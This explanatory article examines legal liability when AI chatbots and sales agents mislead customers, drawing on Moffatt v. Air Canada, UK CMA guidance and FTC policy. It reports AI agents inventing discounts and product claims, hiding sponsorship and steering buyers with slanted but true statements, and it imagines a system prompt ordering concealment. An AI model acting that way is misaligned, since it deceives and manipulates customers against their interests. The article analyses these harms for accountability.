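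Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the full fare and applied for the discount within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Retellings often attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms excluded the claim.

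Rivers held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada's argument about contract terms failed because it never supplied the relevant ones.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. His own figures give damages of C$670.88, but he made two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

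The ruling has little formal authority, and no court in Canada or elsewhere has to follow it. Business Law Today notes that it is "not a court decision", and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and only superficially analysed. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, treats it as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

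Negligence could also be a weak basis for later claims. Air Canada showed no evidence that it had taken care, so Rivers didn't have to decide how much care is enough. A shop that filters and audits its agent's replies could argue that it took reasonable care, even if the agent misled a customer. If a court agreed, the customer would bear the loss caused by the shop's own software.

### What regulators expect

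That argument is much harder to make under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before launch, have people review their conversations regularly and fix problems quickly. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the Act behind it is.

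The CMA also addresses slanted advice. In its example of a service that uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals, the business must disclose how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes steering that harms customers' economic interests as "likely to be unlawful". This wording doesn't require the agent to have said anything false.

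In the United States, the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (Federal Register, 2016) covers advertising that looks like non-commercial content. It came out years before chatbots recommended sponsored products, but it fits them well. An assistant that puts a sponsor's flight into an ordinary answer without disclosing the sponsorship, as many models did in Wu and colleagues' test, presents an advertisement as advice.

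Regulators have also acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. Those are ordinary advertising cases, and they don't settle who is responsible for what a sales agent tells a customer.

### Who should pay

The shop, the vendor that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model could each be held responsible for a false claim. The customer has paid the shop and knows where to find it. The shop also profits from the sale, maintains the product record and decides which promises the agent may make. These are good reasons to let the customer claim from the shop without first working out whose software failed.

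Making the shop cover customers' losses also gives it a reason to choose a more accurate agent. *Selling in the Wild* estimated that about 1.7% of GPT-5.2's conversations and 0.6% of Javo's contained an unsupported claim. If each such claim cost customers £20 on average, Javo would save them about 22p per conversation. A shop that had to cover those losses would be willing to pay up to 22p more per conversation to use Javo.

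In practice the incentive is much weaker, because most misled customers never claim. If one in ten did, the 22p would shrink to about 2p. Fines are supposed to make up the difference.

The argument against holding only the shop responsible is that a small retailer can't inspect or retrain a model, while the vendor can and also sees the same failure on many sites. The UK Act partly accounts for this. A seller that misleads customers in the ways the Act prohibits commits a criminal offence even if it didn't mean to, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and the fault was an accident or someone else's. If another person's act or omission caused the offence, that person commits it too, even if they aren't a trader. This rule could plausibly cover a vendor that disabled a filter to raise sales, or a manufacturer that supplied a false battery life for the catalogue.

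The model's developer usually shouldn't be held responsible for a shop's false claims. It may have trained the model to please people too readily, but it cannot know that a particular shop accepts returns for only 14 days. The exception is when the developer's own assistant recommends sponsored products. The UK rules apply to anyone who promotes another trader's product in the course of business, so the developer is then acting as a seller and should be held responsible as one.

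The most sensible arrangement is probably for the shop to compensate the customer and recover the money from the vendor when the vendor was at fault. Whether the shop can recover it depends on their contract, and a small shop may have to accept terms that limit what the vendor owes. Blame will also get harder to divide as agents act more independently. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that a forum of four UK regulators warned that autonomous systems are making it less clear who is liable.

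### A different claim in every conversation

An advertisement makes the same claim to everyone, so one case can settle whether it is deceptive. A sales agent might invent a filter for one customer and a discount for the next. UK law can still apply, because a single act can be an unfair practice. But the test refers to an average consumer, and it isn't clear who that is when the agent wrote the claim for one person after asking about her home and health.

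Group claims are even harder to bring. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024), which covers online fraud in general, explains that customers who saw different versions of a website find it hard to sue together, and that contracts often require each of them to go to arbitration separately. It adds that many losses are too small to pursue alone. All three obstacles can arise when a language model does the selling, even if nobody planned it.

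Public enforcement addresses only some false claims. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, although state laws let them bring their own claims. Dickinson estimates that the FTC pursues a few dozen cases a year, compared with 358,882 reports of online fraud in 2023. The ratio exaggerates the problem because one case can cover thousands of victims, but the FTC is unlikely to prioritize a shop whose agent occasionally misleads someone about a vacuum cleaner. Dickinson concludes that the existing law is adequate but underenforced, which seems right for fabrications.

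In the UK, the Act's new rights for customers to undo a purchase or claim a discount or damages were not in force as of April 2026. Until they are, rules from 2008 apply. The new rights will cover misleading actions and aggressive selling but not misleading omissions, so a customer misled by what the agent left out would have to rely on other law or on a regulator.

A regulator could look for false claims by sending in test customers. If 0.6% of conversations contain an unsupported claim, 100 independent test conversations have a 45% chance of turning up at least one, and 500 have a 95% chance. Running 500 conversations with simulated customers would be cheap, but the regulator would mostly find problems that those customers' questions happened to expose. An unsupported claim about asthma, for example, would probably be missed unless someone thought to include a question about it.

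### Missing transcripts

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot. Few customers take screenshots, and someone who heard a promise on a telemarketing call may have no proof of it. The seller usually controls the only full record of the conversation.

The tribunal's treatment of missing evidence may help a customer who has no transcript. Air Canada was best placed to show what the discounted fare would have been, and it didn't, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could likewise draw conclusions from a shop's failure to produce a transcript. But if the shop routinely deletes transcripts after a month, perhaps for privacy reasons, it can explain that failure, and the customer has only her memory of the chat to rely on.

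The CMA lists strong audit logs among its suggested safeguards. To settle a dispute, a log would need to include the product record and system prompt from that time, as well as the conversation. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent invented a return period or quoted one that the shop has since changed.

### Steering with true statements

UK and EU rules cover sellers who mislead with true statements, but this kind of deception is difficult to prove. Suppose a reader complains that an assistant praised a sponsored book at length and gave each of four other books one flat sentence. Every sentence was accurate, and she can't name anything false that they led her to believe. The FTC also accepts that leaving out information isn't always deceptive, even when the information would have helped.

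The book's low price also counts against her. The FTC looks closely before bringing a case about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who want repeat business have little reason to deceive. That reasoning is sound for a carton of milk, but less so for steering, because buyers seldom discover it.

Undisclosed sponsorship is a better basis for a case, because hiding a commercial purpose can be a misleading omission. The regulator would still have to show that disclosure was likely to change the average consumer's decision. A seller could cite the small effect of labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, though that result is weaker evidence about overpriced products.

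The system prompt would often be the strongest evidence. An instruction to make a sponsored book more attractive and never reveal the sponsorship would be hard to defend in court. But an agent can also learn to favour some products from training on past sales, without any written instruction. A regulator would then have to show the bias statistically, by comparing how the agent described many products across thousands of conversations.
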